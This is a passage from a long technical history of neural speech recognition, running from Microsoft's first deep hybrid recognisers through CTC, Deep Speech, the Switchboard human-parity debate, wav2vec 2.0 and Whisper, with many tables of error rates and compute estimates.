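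Dahl joined Microsoft as an intern in June 2010. With Dong Yu and others he built a recogniser for Bing voice search, which let people look up businesses and places by phone. In October Yu presented the work at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, where Frank Seide began applying it to telephone conversations. Google and IBM soon built deep networks too. In *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) used two training sets much larger than any reported before for such networks. Knies reports in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* that Microsoft put the method into a commercial service for indexing audio and video the same year. All these recognisers kept the HMM, which some researchers dropped a few years later.

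### What differed from the 1990s

The table compares the largest Berkeley network of the 1990s with the one that Seide, Gang Li and Yu trained on Switchboard in 2011.

| | Berkeley, 1998 | Microsoft, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 1, with 8,000 units | 7, with 2,048 units each |
| Outputs | 54 phones | 9,304 context-dependent states |
| Weights | 2.5 million | 45 million |
| Training speech | 142 hours of news | 309 hours of telephone calls |
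| Pretraining | None | One layer at a time |
| Hardware | Custom processors | Graphics processor |

Using context-dependent outputs was the simplest change. A GMM recogniser could already label each slice of the training speech with one of its shared states, and Microsoft's researchers trained the network to predict those states directly.

Deep networks were harder to train because back-propagation, the usual training procedure, passes the error back through each layer in turn. If each layer halves the error signal, six layers reduce it 64-fold, and the weights near the input hardly change. If each layer doubles it, the signal grows 64-fold, and those weights change far too much. Pretraining avoided both problems by giving the weights sensible values before back-propagation began.

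It worked on one layer at a time and didn't use the labels. The program fed a slice of speech into the layer, switched each hidden unit on or off at random with a probability that depended on the input, and used the hidden units to reconstruct the input. It then computed the hidden units again from the reconstruction and adjusted each weight:

change in w(i, j) = ε × (average of v(i) × h(j) for real data − the same average for reconstructions)

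Here v(i) is an input, h(j) is a hidden unit, w(i, j) is the weight between them and ε is a small step size. Suppose an input and a hidden unit are on together for 60% of the real data but only 40% of the reconstructions. With ε at 0.01, the weight rises by 0.002, which makes the two units more likely to be on together. Once the reconstructions have the same statistics as the data, the changes cancel out. Once a layer was trained, the program used its hidden units' values as the data for the next layer. After the last layer, it added the outputs and trained the whole network with back-propagation.

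### Graphics processors

A graphics processor performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and training a neural network requires calculations similar to those used to draw a scene in a computer game. Chang (2011), in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, reports that graphics cards of the time could do almost 500 such calculations at once.

Dahl, Yu and colleagues found in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs* (2011) that a graphics card trained networks about 30 times faster than their workstation's ordinary processor. Their best voice-search network took about four days to train on 24 hours of speech, and would have taken about four months without the card. Veselý, Burget and Grézl measured a smaller gain of 9.7 times in *Parallel Training of Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2010). They compared their card with highly optimised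 software on an ordinary processor, and their program spent over a third of its time preparing the data.

Veselý and colleagues' network had one hidden layer and about 700,000 weights, like the 4,000-unit network in Ellis and Morgan's study. One pass through 135 hours of speech took 29 minutes on the graphics card. With each second of speech divided into 100 slices, that is about 20 billion weight updates per second, about 260 times the speed of a Spert-II board. The Berkeley run that took 21 days would have taken about 14 hours at this speed.

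Laboratories already had large clusters of ordinary servers, but these were much more useful for training GMMs than neural networks. To train a GMM, each server could process its share of the recordings and send in its totals at the end of a pass. A network updates its weights after every few hundred slices, so the servers would have to exchange data far more often. Chen, Eversole and colleagues (2012) calculated in *Pipelined Back-Propagation for Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* that splitting the recordings among servers would mean moving 400 megabytes of corrections and another 400 megabytes of weights for each server about twice a second.

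They divided the network among the cards in one machine instead. Each card handled certain layers and passed its results to the next card. The cards therefore always used slightly outdated weights, but this did no harm when the batches were small enough. Four cards trained a network 3.3 times as fast as one, with no loss of accuracy. This shortened training without reducing the amount of computation, so it doesn't count as a compute-equivalent gain.

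### The Switchboard experiment

Seide, Li and Yu trained their network on the standard 309 hours of Switchboard calls. It had 45.1 million weights and took 11 neighbouring slices of sound as input. They compared it with a GMM system that used the same recordings, states and language model. The GMM system was trained discriminatively and had 29.4 million parameters, with 40 bell curves for each state. Neither system adapted to the speaker.

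The network reduced the error rate from 27.4% to 18.5% on telephone calls from NIST's 2003 test, and from 23.6% to 16.1% on Switchboard calls from the 2000 test. Both are relative reductions of about 32%. Seide told Chang that the team had hoped for a reduction of 16 to 20%, the range it had seen in voice search.

Training took about 20 days of computation, according to Chang. Chen and colleagues at Microsoft later reported 5.4 days for a network of the same size on one graphics card, not counting pretraining and a second round of training on relabelled speech.

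IBM's 2004 recogniser already had a lower error rate on telephone speech than this 18.5%, reaching 16.1% on the full 2003 test, though it used speaker adaptation, several passes and far more training speech. By 2012 Chen and colleagues at Microsoft had reached 15.6% on the calls that Seide's team used, with 2,000 hours of training speech and a single pass. Training that network took 59 days.

### The gain measured in hours of speech

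In their 2012 review, Hinton and colleagues collected results from Microsoft, Google and IBM. All the figures are word error rates except those for voice search, which are percentages of sentences with an error.

| Task | Hours of speech | Deep network | GMM, same data | GMM, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2003 test | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard, 2000 test | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
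| Broadcast news | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | – |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | – |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3% | – | 16.0% (far more) |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | – |

The networks made fewer errors than the GMM systems on every task, but the reduction was much smaller on broadcast news (7%) and YouTube (9%) than on Switchboard. On those two tasks, the GMM systems adapted to each speaker, and the networks received the adapted features as input. Google also made its YouTube network narrower, with only 1,000 units in most layers, because its 17,552 outputs required so much computation.

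On the 2003 test in the Switchboard rows, a GMM system trained on 2,000 hours of speech matched the network trained on 309, so using the network had roughly the same effect as having 6.5 times as much training data. The true factor was probably higher, because the GMM system also adapted to speakers, made several passes and combined the results.

Chen and colleagues at Microsoft give a fairer comparison, with a single pass and no adaptation in either system. Increasing the training speech from 309 to 2,000 hours reduced the GMM's error on the 2003 test from 27.4% to 23.0%. Their network reached 19.8% with 309 hours. If the GMM's error kept falling along a power law, it would need about 32 times as much speech as the network to match it. On the 2000 test, the extra speech lowered the GMM's error only from 23.6% to 21.7%, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 1,300. These estimates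 differ too much to provide a reliable figure, but both suggest that a factor of 6.5 is too low.

Results from voice search support the same conclusion. Dahl and colleagues cite a GMM that got 62.9% of sentences right after training on 2,100 hours of speech. Their network got 69.6% right after training on 24 hours, so the GMM had about 88 times as much data. However, the GMM had only maximum-likelihood training, and the transcripts for most of its recordings were about 90% accurate.

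The network needed fewer hours of speech than the GMMs but far more computation for each hour, so the reduction in hours is not a compute-equivalent gain. Microsoft's papers don't report the computation used to train the GMMs.

The network also used more computation during recognition, because it applied nearly all its weights to every slice. Hinton and colleagues report that a deep network at first needed 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech. Storing the weights with less precision and using fast instructions on an ordinary processor cut this to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

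### Which ingredient mattered

Several teams removed or changed one factor at a time. The voice-search figures below are sentence error rates on Dahl and colleagues' development set. The three results for one Switchboard set come from Hinton and colleagues' review, and the results for 2,100 hours of speech come from *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Maas, Qi and colleagues, 2014).

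| Change | Test | Error before and after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent outputs, one hidden layer | Voice search | 40.7% to 31.9% | 22% |
| Context-dependent outputs, three hidden layers | Voice search | 35.8% to 30.4% | 15% |
| Pretraining, two hidden layers | Voice search | 31.8% to 30.5% | 4% |
| Five hidden layers instead of one | Voice search | 31.9% to 29.7% | 7% |
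| Neighbouring slices as input | Switchboard, 309 hours | 29.4% to 25.7% | 13% |
| Seven hidden layers instead of one, equal weights | Switchboard, 309 hours | 25.7% to 19.6% | 24% |
| Relabelling the training speech | Switchboard, 309 hours | 19.6% to 18.6% | 5% |
| Five hidden layers instead of one, equal weights | Telephone calls, 2,100 hours | 25.8% to 20.6% | 20% |
| 11 times as many weights, five hidden layers | Telephone calls, 2,100 hours | 20.6% to 19.1% | 7% |

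Context-dependent outputs mattered most in voice search. A network with one hidden layer and no pretraining got 68.0% of the development sentences right when it used them, compared with 65.5% for the best GMM. Even a network with three pretrained layers got only 64.2% right when its outputs were phone states.

Depth made a large difference on telephone speech. A wide network with one hidden layer, 9,304 outputs and neighbouring slices of speech as input beat the GMM by only 6%. A seven-layer network with the same number of weights beat it by 28%, before any relabelling.

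In Maas and colleagues' experiments, a three-layer network with 36 million weights had an error rate of 21.4%, while a one-layer network with 200 million had 24.3%. The larger network needed about 5.6 times as much compute for each pass and was still less accurate. Assuming equal numbers of passes, the compute-equivalent gain from depth was therefore more than 5.6, and perhaps no one-layer network of any size could have matched the deeper one. Five-layer networks made about 20% fewer errors than one-layer networks of the same size at 36, 100 and 200 million weights, so the gain from depth did not depend on scale over this range. Even the smallest of these networks had 14 times as many weights as Berkeley's largest.

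Maas and colleagues found that going from one hidden layer to three helped more than any increase in size. Going from five layers to seven gained almost nothing, while larger networks kept improving slowly. The researchers write at one point that depth matters much more than size, which fits the shallower networks, and conclude that size was the most critical factor, which fits the deeper ones. Larger networks also needed more training speech. With 300 hours, increasing the number of weights from 36 million to 200 million cut the error on the training recordings from 17.5% to 11.6%, but the error on new calls only from 21.2% to 20.9%.

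The same team tried convolutional networks, which detect the same local pattern at different frequencies and times. With the best features for each design and equal numbers of weights, the convolutional network had an error rate of 22.0%, against 21.2% for the plain network. Deng and colleagues thought convolution across frequencies worked much better, so its value was still in dispute. Maas and colleagues also used speaker-adapted features for both their GMM and their plain network, and the network still made 27% fewer errors. This is some evidence that the gain over GMMs did not come just from leaving out speaker adaptation.

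Pretraining started the revival but turned out to matter least. On Switchboard it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point, and by even less in networks with five or more layers. In voice search, doubling the speech used for pretraining raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 69.8%, whereas doubling the labelled speech raised it to 71.7%. Pretraining also took 62 of the roughly 96 hours needed to train Dahl and colleagues' best network. Deng and colleagues concluded that it was unnecessary with a very large amount of labelled speech, as long as the random starting weights had the right scale. Hinton, who had helped invent the method, agreed that it was often unnecessary. It remained useful where labelled speech was scarce.

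### Why it had not worked earlier

The researchers differed in how much they attributed to hardware. Microsoft attributed the timing to computing power, which had become sufficient only a few years before. Maas and colleagues attributed the delay to slow computers and too little training speech, and considered the new networks quite similar to the old ones. Deng and colleagues pointed to depth, more outputs, and sensible starting weights combined with much faster hardware.

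Yu told Chang that the older networks lost out to GMMs, which were more accurate on large vocabularies once they had discriminative training. Seide said researchers had commonly, but mistakenly, assumed that a network could not learn to tell apart hundreds or thousands of context-dependent states.

These explanations are compatible, because slow machines also made mistaken beliefs harder to correct. Deng and colleagues write that even on graphics cards, training was at first too slow for anyone to test which parts of the method made it work. The original design rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses".

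### What a researcher could have done in 1999

Most of the methods a researcher would have needed to train these networks on a 2011 graphics card already existed in 1999. Back-propagation, hybrid systems, neighbouring slices of audio as input and relabelling were all in use, and GMM recognisers had lists of shared context-dependent states. Laboratories also had the Switchboard recordings. Hinton and colleagues note that a network with two hidden layers and no pretraining could beat a discriminatively trained GMM on Switchboard, provided it predicted context-dependent states.

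The researcher would still have had to decide to use those states as outputs and find out how to set the starting weights of deeper networks. With runs that took hours instead of weeks, trial and error might have been enough. But faster hardware did not immediately lead everyone to a new design. Veselý and colleagues used a suitable card in 2010 to train a network with one hidden layer and 135 context-independent outputs, though they expected faster training to encourage research into better network structures.

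Conversely, a researcher who knew the 2011 methods but had only 1999 hardware would have trained networks far more slowly. Chen and colleagues' timings imply that a graphics card performed roughly 80 billion weight updates per second on the Switchboard network, about 150 times the average speed of Berkeley's 21-day run. The 5.4 days of training would have taken more than two years on Berkeley's equipment, too slow for anyone to have developed the method through repeated experiments.

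Hardware in the 1990s was fast enough to train a one-layer network with context-dependent outputs. Dahl and colleagues' one-layer voice-search network had 429 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 761 outputs, or about 2.4 million weights, almost exactly as many as the largest Berkeley network. Training it with twelve passes through 24 hours of speech would have taken about five days on the equipment used for the 21-day run. The advantage over GMMs might have been smaller on broadcast news, where the best systems used thousands of states, and Dahl and colleagues thought their one-layer result might be unusually strong. Still, slow hardware explains the lack of large, deep networks in the 1990s much better than the lack of context-dependent outputs.

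## End-to-end training and the human-parity results, 2014–2017

Training a deep hybrid still required a pronunciation dictionary and an older recogniser to label every slice of speech with an HMM state. The labels were necessary because a transcript lists the words in order without showing when each one begins. End-to-end training does without the labels and the dictionary by teaching one network to turn sound directly into letters. Baidu's recognisers of 2014 and 2015 did this with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves, Fernández and colleagues had introduced in *Connectionist temporal classification* (2006).

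### Summing over alignments

At each time step, a CTC network outputs a probability for every letter and for a blank, which stands for no letter. The program turns a string of these into text by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. With "–" for the blank, "hh–e–ll–lo" becomes "hello". The blank between "ll" and "lo" keeps the two l's in "hello" from merging into one.

Many strings produce the same text. Suppose a recording has three slices, and for each one the network gives the letter "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. There are eight possible strings:

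| Symbols for the three slices | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a a a | a | 0.064 |
| a a – | a | 0.096 |
| – a a | a | 0.096 |
| a – – | a | 0.144 |
| – a – | a | 0.144 |
| – – a | a | 0.144 |
| a – a | aa | 0.096 |
| – – – | (nothing) | 0.216 |

The most likely single string is three blanks, so a program that picked the best symbol at each step would print nothing. But six strings give "a", and their probabilities add up to 0.688, more than three times the probability of three blanks. Training adjusts the weights to increase this sum for the correct transcript. Nobody has to mark where the "a" occurs, because the sum includes every possible position.

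Real recordings have far too many alignments to list. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, puts the number at about 10^40 for 50 letters in 100 time steps. CTC avoids listing them with dynamic programming, as Dragon did in the 1970s. When two alignments reach the same point in the text at the same step, Dragon's method keeps the better score, while CTC adds the two:

α(t, s) = [α(t−1, s) + α(t−1, s−1) + α(t−1, s−2)] × p(t, s)

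Here s is a position in the transcript, which has a blank before, between and after the letters. α(t, s) is the total probability of all partial alignments at position s at step t, and p(t, s) is the network's probability for the symbol at position s at step t. The third term covers alignments that skip a blank, which is allowed only between two different letters.

Hannun also shows that CTC is a special kind of HMM, with letters and blanks as its states and equal probabilities for all permitted moves. CTC also assumes that, given the recording, the symbol at one step doesn't depend on the symbols at other steps. If someone says "triple A", both "triple A" and "AAA" are good transcripts, but the network can't make its later letters match the version it started with. CTC recognisers therefore usually still need a separate language model.

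The 2006 paper found that CTC did better than both an HMM and a hybrid on TIMIT, the small collection of read sentences. In *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (2008), a single recurrent network got 24.6% of phones wrong, about the same as combinations of several classifiers. Work on larger vocabularies came much later. *First-Pass Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition using Bi-Directional Recurrent DNNs* (2014) still called its results on Wall Street Journal sentences "fairly competitive".

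### Deep Speech and the value of more data

Later in 2014, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu trained a CTC network on far more speech. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) describes a network with five hidden layers, only one of them recurrent, because recurrent layers are the hardest to divide among processors. The researchers had over 7,000 hours of recordings, 5,000 of which Baidu had collected. They mixed in new background noise on each pass, so the network trained on more than 100,000 hours of different audio. In a separate test with 5,000 hours of speech, training with added noise reduced the error on noisy recordings from 28.7% to 22.6% and made almost no difference on clean ones.

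They used only telephone speech for NIST's 2000 telephone test. The results below cover both halves of that test, Switchboard and CallHome. CallHome is a set of calls between friends and relatives.

| Recogniser | Hours of speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GMM with discriminative training | 300 | 25.8% |
| Best deep hybrid | 300 | 18.4% |
| Deep Speech | 300 | 25.9% |
| Maas and colleagues' deep hybrid | 2,000 | 19.9% |
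| Deep Speech, four networks combined | 2,300 | 16.0% |

When trained on 300 hours of speech, the end-to-end network was no better than a GMM and made 41% more errors than the best hybrid, which had an error rate of 18.4%. It had the lowest error rate in the table after training on 2,300 hours, though part of that improvement came from combining four networks, and nobody had trained the hybrid on the larger set. Still, the gain from CTC probably depended on the amount of data, since a laboratory with only 300 hours would have had good reason to reject the method. The end-to-end network was also not yet the best system for Switchboard calls. Its 16.0% average and 19.3% error rate on CallHome imply about 12.7% on Switchboard, where a hybrid had already reached 10.4%.

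In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) increased the English training speech to 11,940 hours and trained a similar recogniser for Mandarin on 9,400 hours. Training one model took tens of exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations). This would have taken three to six weeks on a single graphics processor, but the researchers used 8 or 16 together and finished in three to five days.

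Sixteen processors together performed about 50 trillion operations per second, so a run of that length used between 1.3 × 10^19 and 2.2 × 10^19 operations. Berkeley's 21-day run in 1998 used about 6 × 10^15, counting six operations per weight update. Training compute therefore grew 2,000- to 4,000-fold in 17 years, doubling about every 18 months.

Amodei and colleagues then trained a network with 68 million weights on random samples of their English data:

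| Share of data | Hours | Error, ordinary speech | Error, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 10% | 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 20% | 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 50% | 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 100% | 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Deep Speech 2 reports that the word error rate fell by about 40% for each tenfold increase in training data. That is accurate for the second tenfold increase, which reduced the error by 39% on ordinary speech and 41% on noisy speech. The first reduced it by 53% and 55% respectively, so returns were diminishing. At the later rate, halving the error on ordinary speech would take about 26 times as much data, or over 300,000 hours.

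Even the later rate is much better than the rate in Ellis and Morgan's 1999 experiments. Each doubling of the training speech removed about 14% of the errors for Baidu's network, compared with 6% for Berkeley's 4,000-unit network. The two teams used different tests and very different amounts of speech. An end-to-end network also has to learn spelling and pronunciation from its recordings, whereas Berkeley's recogniser had a dictionary. Some of the steep improvement is therefore due to how badly such a network does with little data.

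Some design changes helped only in networks of a certain size. Batch normalisation, introduced in 2015, keeps the inputs to each unit in a standard range during training. It raised the error of a network with one recurrent layer from 13.6% to 14.4%, but lowered that of a network with seven from 10.8% to 9.5%. A more elaborate recurrent unit reduced the error from 9.8% to 7.8% in networks with 38 million weights and five recurrent layers. At 100 million weights it had no advantage, although the network with the simpler unit had more layers in that comparison.

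Baidu compared its recogniser with paid online workers, using the better of two human transcripts for each clip. The recogniser made fewer errors on one set of newspaper sentences (3.6% against 5.0%) but many more on speech recorded in real noise (21.8% against 11.8%).

### Two measurements of human error

On Switchboard, the lowest error rates still came from hybrids. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reported 8.0%. In September 2016, *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported 6.2%. A month later the same group published *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), and IBM published its own measurements in response, in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017).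 Microsoft's last result in the series is in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017).

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's recogniser, 2016 (revised February 2017) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's recogniser, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's recogniser, August 2017 | 5.1% | – |
| People, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
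| People, measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft measured the accuracy of ordinary professional transcription by adding the test recordings to a weekly batch for its usual transcription company, without telling the transcribers about the experiment. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the result. Both heard the same short, separate segments as the machine, so they couldn't use the rest of the conversation to work out an unclear word.

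IBM wanted to know how well people could do with more care. Its contractor chose transcribers for their past performance and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Three people transcribed everything independently, taking 12 to 14 times the length of the audio, and a fourth checked their work. IBM reported the result of the transcriber with the lowest error rate on the test. This slightly overstates human accuracy, but the other two were close behind on Switchboard, with error rates of 5.2% and 5.6%.

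The results for CallHome differ much more. Even IBM's least accurate transcriber had an error rate of 8.7% before checking, below Microsoft's 11.3%, so picking the best transcriber cannot explain the difference. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, suggest that IBM's transcribers did better partly because they could hear whole conversations. Microsoft's transcribers also left out more words, omitting "I" 73 times, compared with 20 times in the best of IBM's transcripts.

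### Objections to human parity

IBM's researchers rejected Microsoft's claim of parity. By their measurement, people still made fewer errors than both companies' recognisers on Switchboard in March 2017, and IBM's recogniser made about 50% more errors than the best transcriber on CallHome. That August, Microsoft matched the 5.1% human error rate IBM had measured on Switchboard, but left CallHome to future work.

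The Switchboard half of the test is also small, with about two hours of speech from 40 speakers. Saon and colleagues tested their recogniser on four other sets of telephone calls, which researchers had not used for over a decade, and got error rates of 7.1 to 8.3%. They considered the average over all their tests, about 8%, more realistic than 5.5%. But they didn't measure human error on the four older sets, so those calls may have been harder.

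Another objection is that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers also appear in the training recordings, so a network could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this for Microsoft's recogniser. Its error rate was 5.9% for the speakers in its training data and 7.5% for the other four. The human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, had error rates of 6.0% and 7.7% for the same two groups. The four new speakers therefore seem to have been harder for both the recogniser and the humans to transcribe. With only four new speakers, though, a small advantage from familiar voices could easily go undetected.

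Stolcke and Droppo also showed visitors to a speech conference pairs of faulty transcripts, one by a person and one by the machine. The visitors identified the human one in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Microsoft's result is good evidence that a machine matched routine commercial transcription on this test. IBM's result shows that careful people did much better on informal calls. Faria and colleagues later found that machines were clearly ahead on Switchboard alone. Under their corrected scoring, a newer IBM recogniser had an error rate of 2.3%, against 4.3% and 4.8% for the two most accurate paid human transcription services. The machine had some advantages, since it received the calls already cut into utterances and its developers had tuned some of its settings on the test itself.

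### Old structures and new components

The Microsoft researchers attributed their success to convolutional and recurrent networks, and wrote that "the basic structures have been well known for a long period". Researchers had applied both kinds of network to speech by the early 1990s, and the LSTM, the recurrent design Microsoft used, dates from 1997. This supports the view that faster computers made old algorithms useful.

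But the networks of 2016 also contained newer parts. One of Microsoft's convolutional networks had 49 layers. It relied on batch normalisation and on shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, a design from 2015. The table shows this network's results on Switchboard as the researchers added further components.

| Addition | Error before and after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
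| A list of 100 numbers describing the speaker's voice | 11.1% to 10.0% | 10% |
| A new form of discriminative training | 10.0% to 8.6% | 14% |
| Neural language models | 8.6% to 6.6% | 23% |
| Combination with other networks | 6.6% to 5.8% | 12% |

On a logarithmic scale, the language models account for about 40% of the total fall. The researchers kept the older model based on counts of short word sequences and combined it with LSTMs that could use all the earlier words in an utterance. Some of the LSTMs processed the sentence backwards. The new discriminative training compared the correct transcript with all possible sequences of sounds, rather than with a list of likely alternatives. It ran on a graphics processor at about 100 times the speed of speech, so 2,000 hours of speech would take about 20 hours. In 2004, IBM had needed 80 processor-days for one pass through the same amount.

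More computation did not always improve accuracy much. Microsoft measured how long each type of network took to make one training pass through 2,000 hours of speech on a single graphics processor. The times are given below, with error rates that include the first two additions above.

| Acoustic model | Days per pass | Switchboard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deep network | 1 | 10.2% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 2 | 8.9% |
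| Convolutional network, 22 layers | 19 | 8.5% |
| Convolutional network, 49 layers | 50 | 8.6% |

The LSTM made 13% fewer errors than the plain network for about twice the training time. In Maas and colleagues' experiments, making a plain network 11 times larger had removed only 7% of the errors. If that rate continued, a plain network would need about 75 times the compute to match the LSTM. Allowing for the LSTM's longer training time, its compute-equivalent gain would be about 40. This figure is rough because it combines two different tests and treats running time as a measure of computation. The convolutional networks needed far more time for a small further improvement, though they were useful in combination with other networks because they made different mistakes.

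Microsoft could train such networks in a reasonable time only by spreading the work over many processors. Splitting the recordings among servers had been impractical in 2012 because the servers would have had to exchange too much data. Microsoft's software now rounded each weight's correction to a single bit and added the rounding error to the next correction, so that errors did not build up. This reduced the traffic 32-fold, and training times fell from months to between one and three weeks. The rounding did not reduce the amount of arithmetic, but the researchers wrote that their work would not have been feasible without it.

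## Models trained on unlabelled and web audio, 2020–2026

End-to-end recognisers needed thousands of hours of transcribed speech, which is slow to produce. Recordings without transcripts are far more plentiful, and so are web recordings with existing but often inaccurate captions. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers trained recognisers on both kinds at very large scale, using self-supervised pretraining for the untranscribed audio and weak supervision for the captioned audio.

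### Learning from audio without transcripts

In *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), Baevski, Zhou and colleagues at Facebook trained a network to fill in missing stretches of speech. A stack of convolutional layers turns the raw sound into one list of numbers every 20 milliseconds. The training program replaces about half of these lists with the same filler, in stretches that average 0.3 seconds. A Transformer then reads the whole sequence, including the filler, and produces a new list of numbers for every position.

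A separate component, the quantiser, rounds the original lists to a limited set of sound units. It picks one entry from each of two tables with 320 entries, which allows 102,400 different units. Nobody defines these units in advance, because the network learns the tables during training. At each hidden position, the Transformer's output has to match the true unit better than 100 decoys, which the program takes from other hidden positions in the same recording. Training raises this probability:

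P(true unit) = exp(s(true) / 0.1) / sum over all 101 candidates of exp(s / 0.1)

Here s is the similarity between the Transformer's output and a candidate, from −1 to 1. The probability is about 1% if every candidate is equally similar, and about 80% if the similarity is 0.8 for the true unit and 0.2 for each decoy.

Rounding the targets makes the training task harder but the finished recogniser more accurate. When Baevski and colleagues left the targets unrounded, the network identified the right one 78% of the time instead of 62%, but the recogniser's error rate rose from 8.0% to 8.6%. Unrounded targets contain details of the speaker and the background, which help the network identify the right target without learning much about speech.

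In the last step, fine-tuning, the researchers added one layer that converts the Transformer's output into letters, then trained the network on transcribed speech with CTC, which Baidu's recognisers also used.

### What pretraining saved

The largest network had 317 million weights. It trained for 5.2 days on 128 graphics processors, going through 53,200 hours of audiobook recordings about 30 times. At six operations per weight for each time step, that comes to about 5 × 10^20 operations, 25 to 40 times as many as a Deep Speech 2 run. Berkeley's 1998 equipment would have needed about 5,000 years to do the same training.

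The test was LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings split into a clean half and a harder half. The table gives the word error rate on each.

| Transcribed speech | With a language model | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.8% / 8.2% | 40.2% / 38.7% |
| 1 hour | 2.9% / 5.8% | 17.2% / 20.3% |
| 10 hours | 2.6% / 4.9% | 6.3% / 10.0% |
| 100 hours | 2.0% / 4.0% | 3.1% / 6.3% |
| 960 hours | 1.8% / 3.3% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
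| 960 hours, no pretraining | 2.1% / 4.6% | 3.0% / 7.7% |

The famous ten-minute result depended heavily on a language model trained on a large body of text. Ten minutes is only 48 short recordings, too few for a network to learn English spelling. Without the language model, the network got about four words in ten wrong.

Pretraining saves labels because the network has already learned to tell speech sounds apart, so the transcripts only have to show which letters go with them. Without pretraining, the network needed 960 hours of transcripts to reach error rates of 2.1% on the clean half and 4.6% on the harder half (last row of the table). Interpolating between the rows for 10 and 100 hours suggests that the pretrained network would have needed about 65 hours to match the first figure and about 20 to match the second, which is 15 to 45 times less transcription. But pretraining took roughly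 ten times as much computation as fine-tuning on all 960 hours.

Some of the benefit came from the extra audio and some from the method. Pretraining on only the 960 hours later used for fine-tuning reduced the error on the harder half from 4.6% to 4.1%, while pretraining on 53,200 hours reduced it to 3.3%. The method also improved on its predecessor, which learned its sound units in an earlier step. With the same unlabelled audio, ten minutes of transcripts and the same kind of language model, the new method had an error of 15.6% on the harder half, compared with 25.2% for its predecessor.

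### Whisper

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of web audio with transcripts, without a self-supervised step. About 117,000 of those hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired non-English speech with English translations.

OpenAI chose a standard Transformer for Whisper so that any improvement would come from the data and not from the design. The encoder takes in 30 seconds of sound, and the decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, based on the sound and the text so far. The decoder therefore also works as a language model, which usually had to be added separately to CTC recognisers.

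Most of the new work went into cleaning the data. Many transcripts on the web are the output of other recognisers, and the researchers removed those they could detect, such as transcripts written all in capitals or without commas. They also dropped recordings whose language didn't match the transcript. After training a first model, they inspected by hand the large sources on which it made the most errors. Even so, most of the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh speech with English translations turned out to be English speech with English captions.

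Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on datasets it had not been trained on. They compared it with a wav2vec 2.0 model that was trained on LibriSpeech and matched Whisper's error rate on that dataset.

| Test | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean half | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Newspaper sentences, read aloud | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Calls between family members | 34.8% | 17.6% |
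| Dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |

Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average across all the tests except the first. The comparison slightly understates what pretraining can do, because this wav2vec model was trained only on LibriSpeech audiobooks and had no separate language model. A stronger wav2vec model, trained on far more unlabelled audio, had an average error rate of 24.6% on the twelve collections other than LibriSpeech. Whisper's was 13.4%, still 45% lower.

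A third recogniser in the same paper makes the result harder to interpret. NVIDIA had trained it on a mixture of existing transcribed collections, probably including speech from several of those used in the twelve tests. It averaged 12.7% on those tests, slightly better than Whisper, but did worse on dinner parties (30.5%) and distant microphones (39.9%). Variety in the training speech may have mattered as much as the number of hours. Similarly, Microsoft's 5.1% on Switchboard in 2017 was far below Whisper's 13.8%, but Microsoft had trained on calls of the same kind.

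Four human transcription services did better than Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point on 25 recordings that included broadcasts, phone calls and meetings.

### Bigger models and more hours

OpenAI trained Whisper in five sizes. The English column shows the average of the error rates that Radford and colleagues list for 14 collections of English speech, and the last column shows the average error rate on audiobooks in seven other European languages.

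| Weights | English | Dinner parties | Accented English | Seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 million | 24.1% | 49.6% | 18.8% | 32.5% |
| 74 million | 18.9% | 40.2% | 17.5% | 23.0% |
| 244 million | 14.0% | 29.3% | 19.2% | 13.9% |
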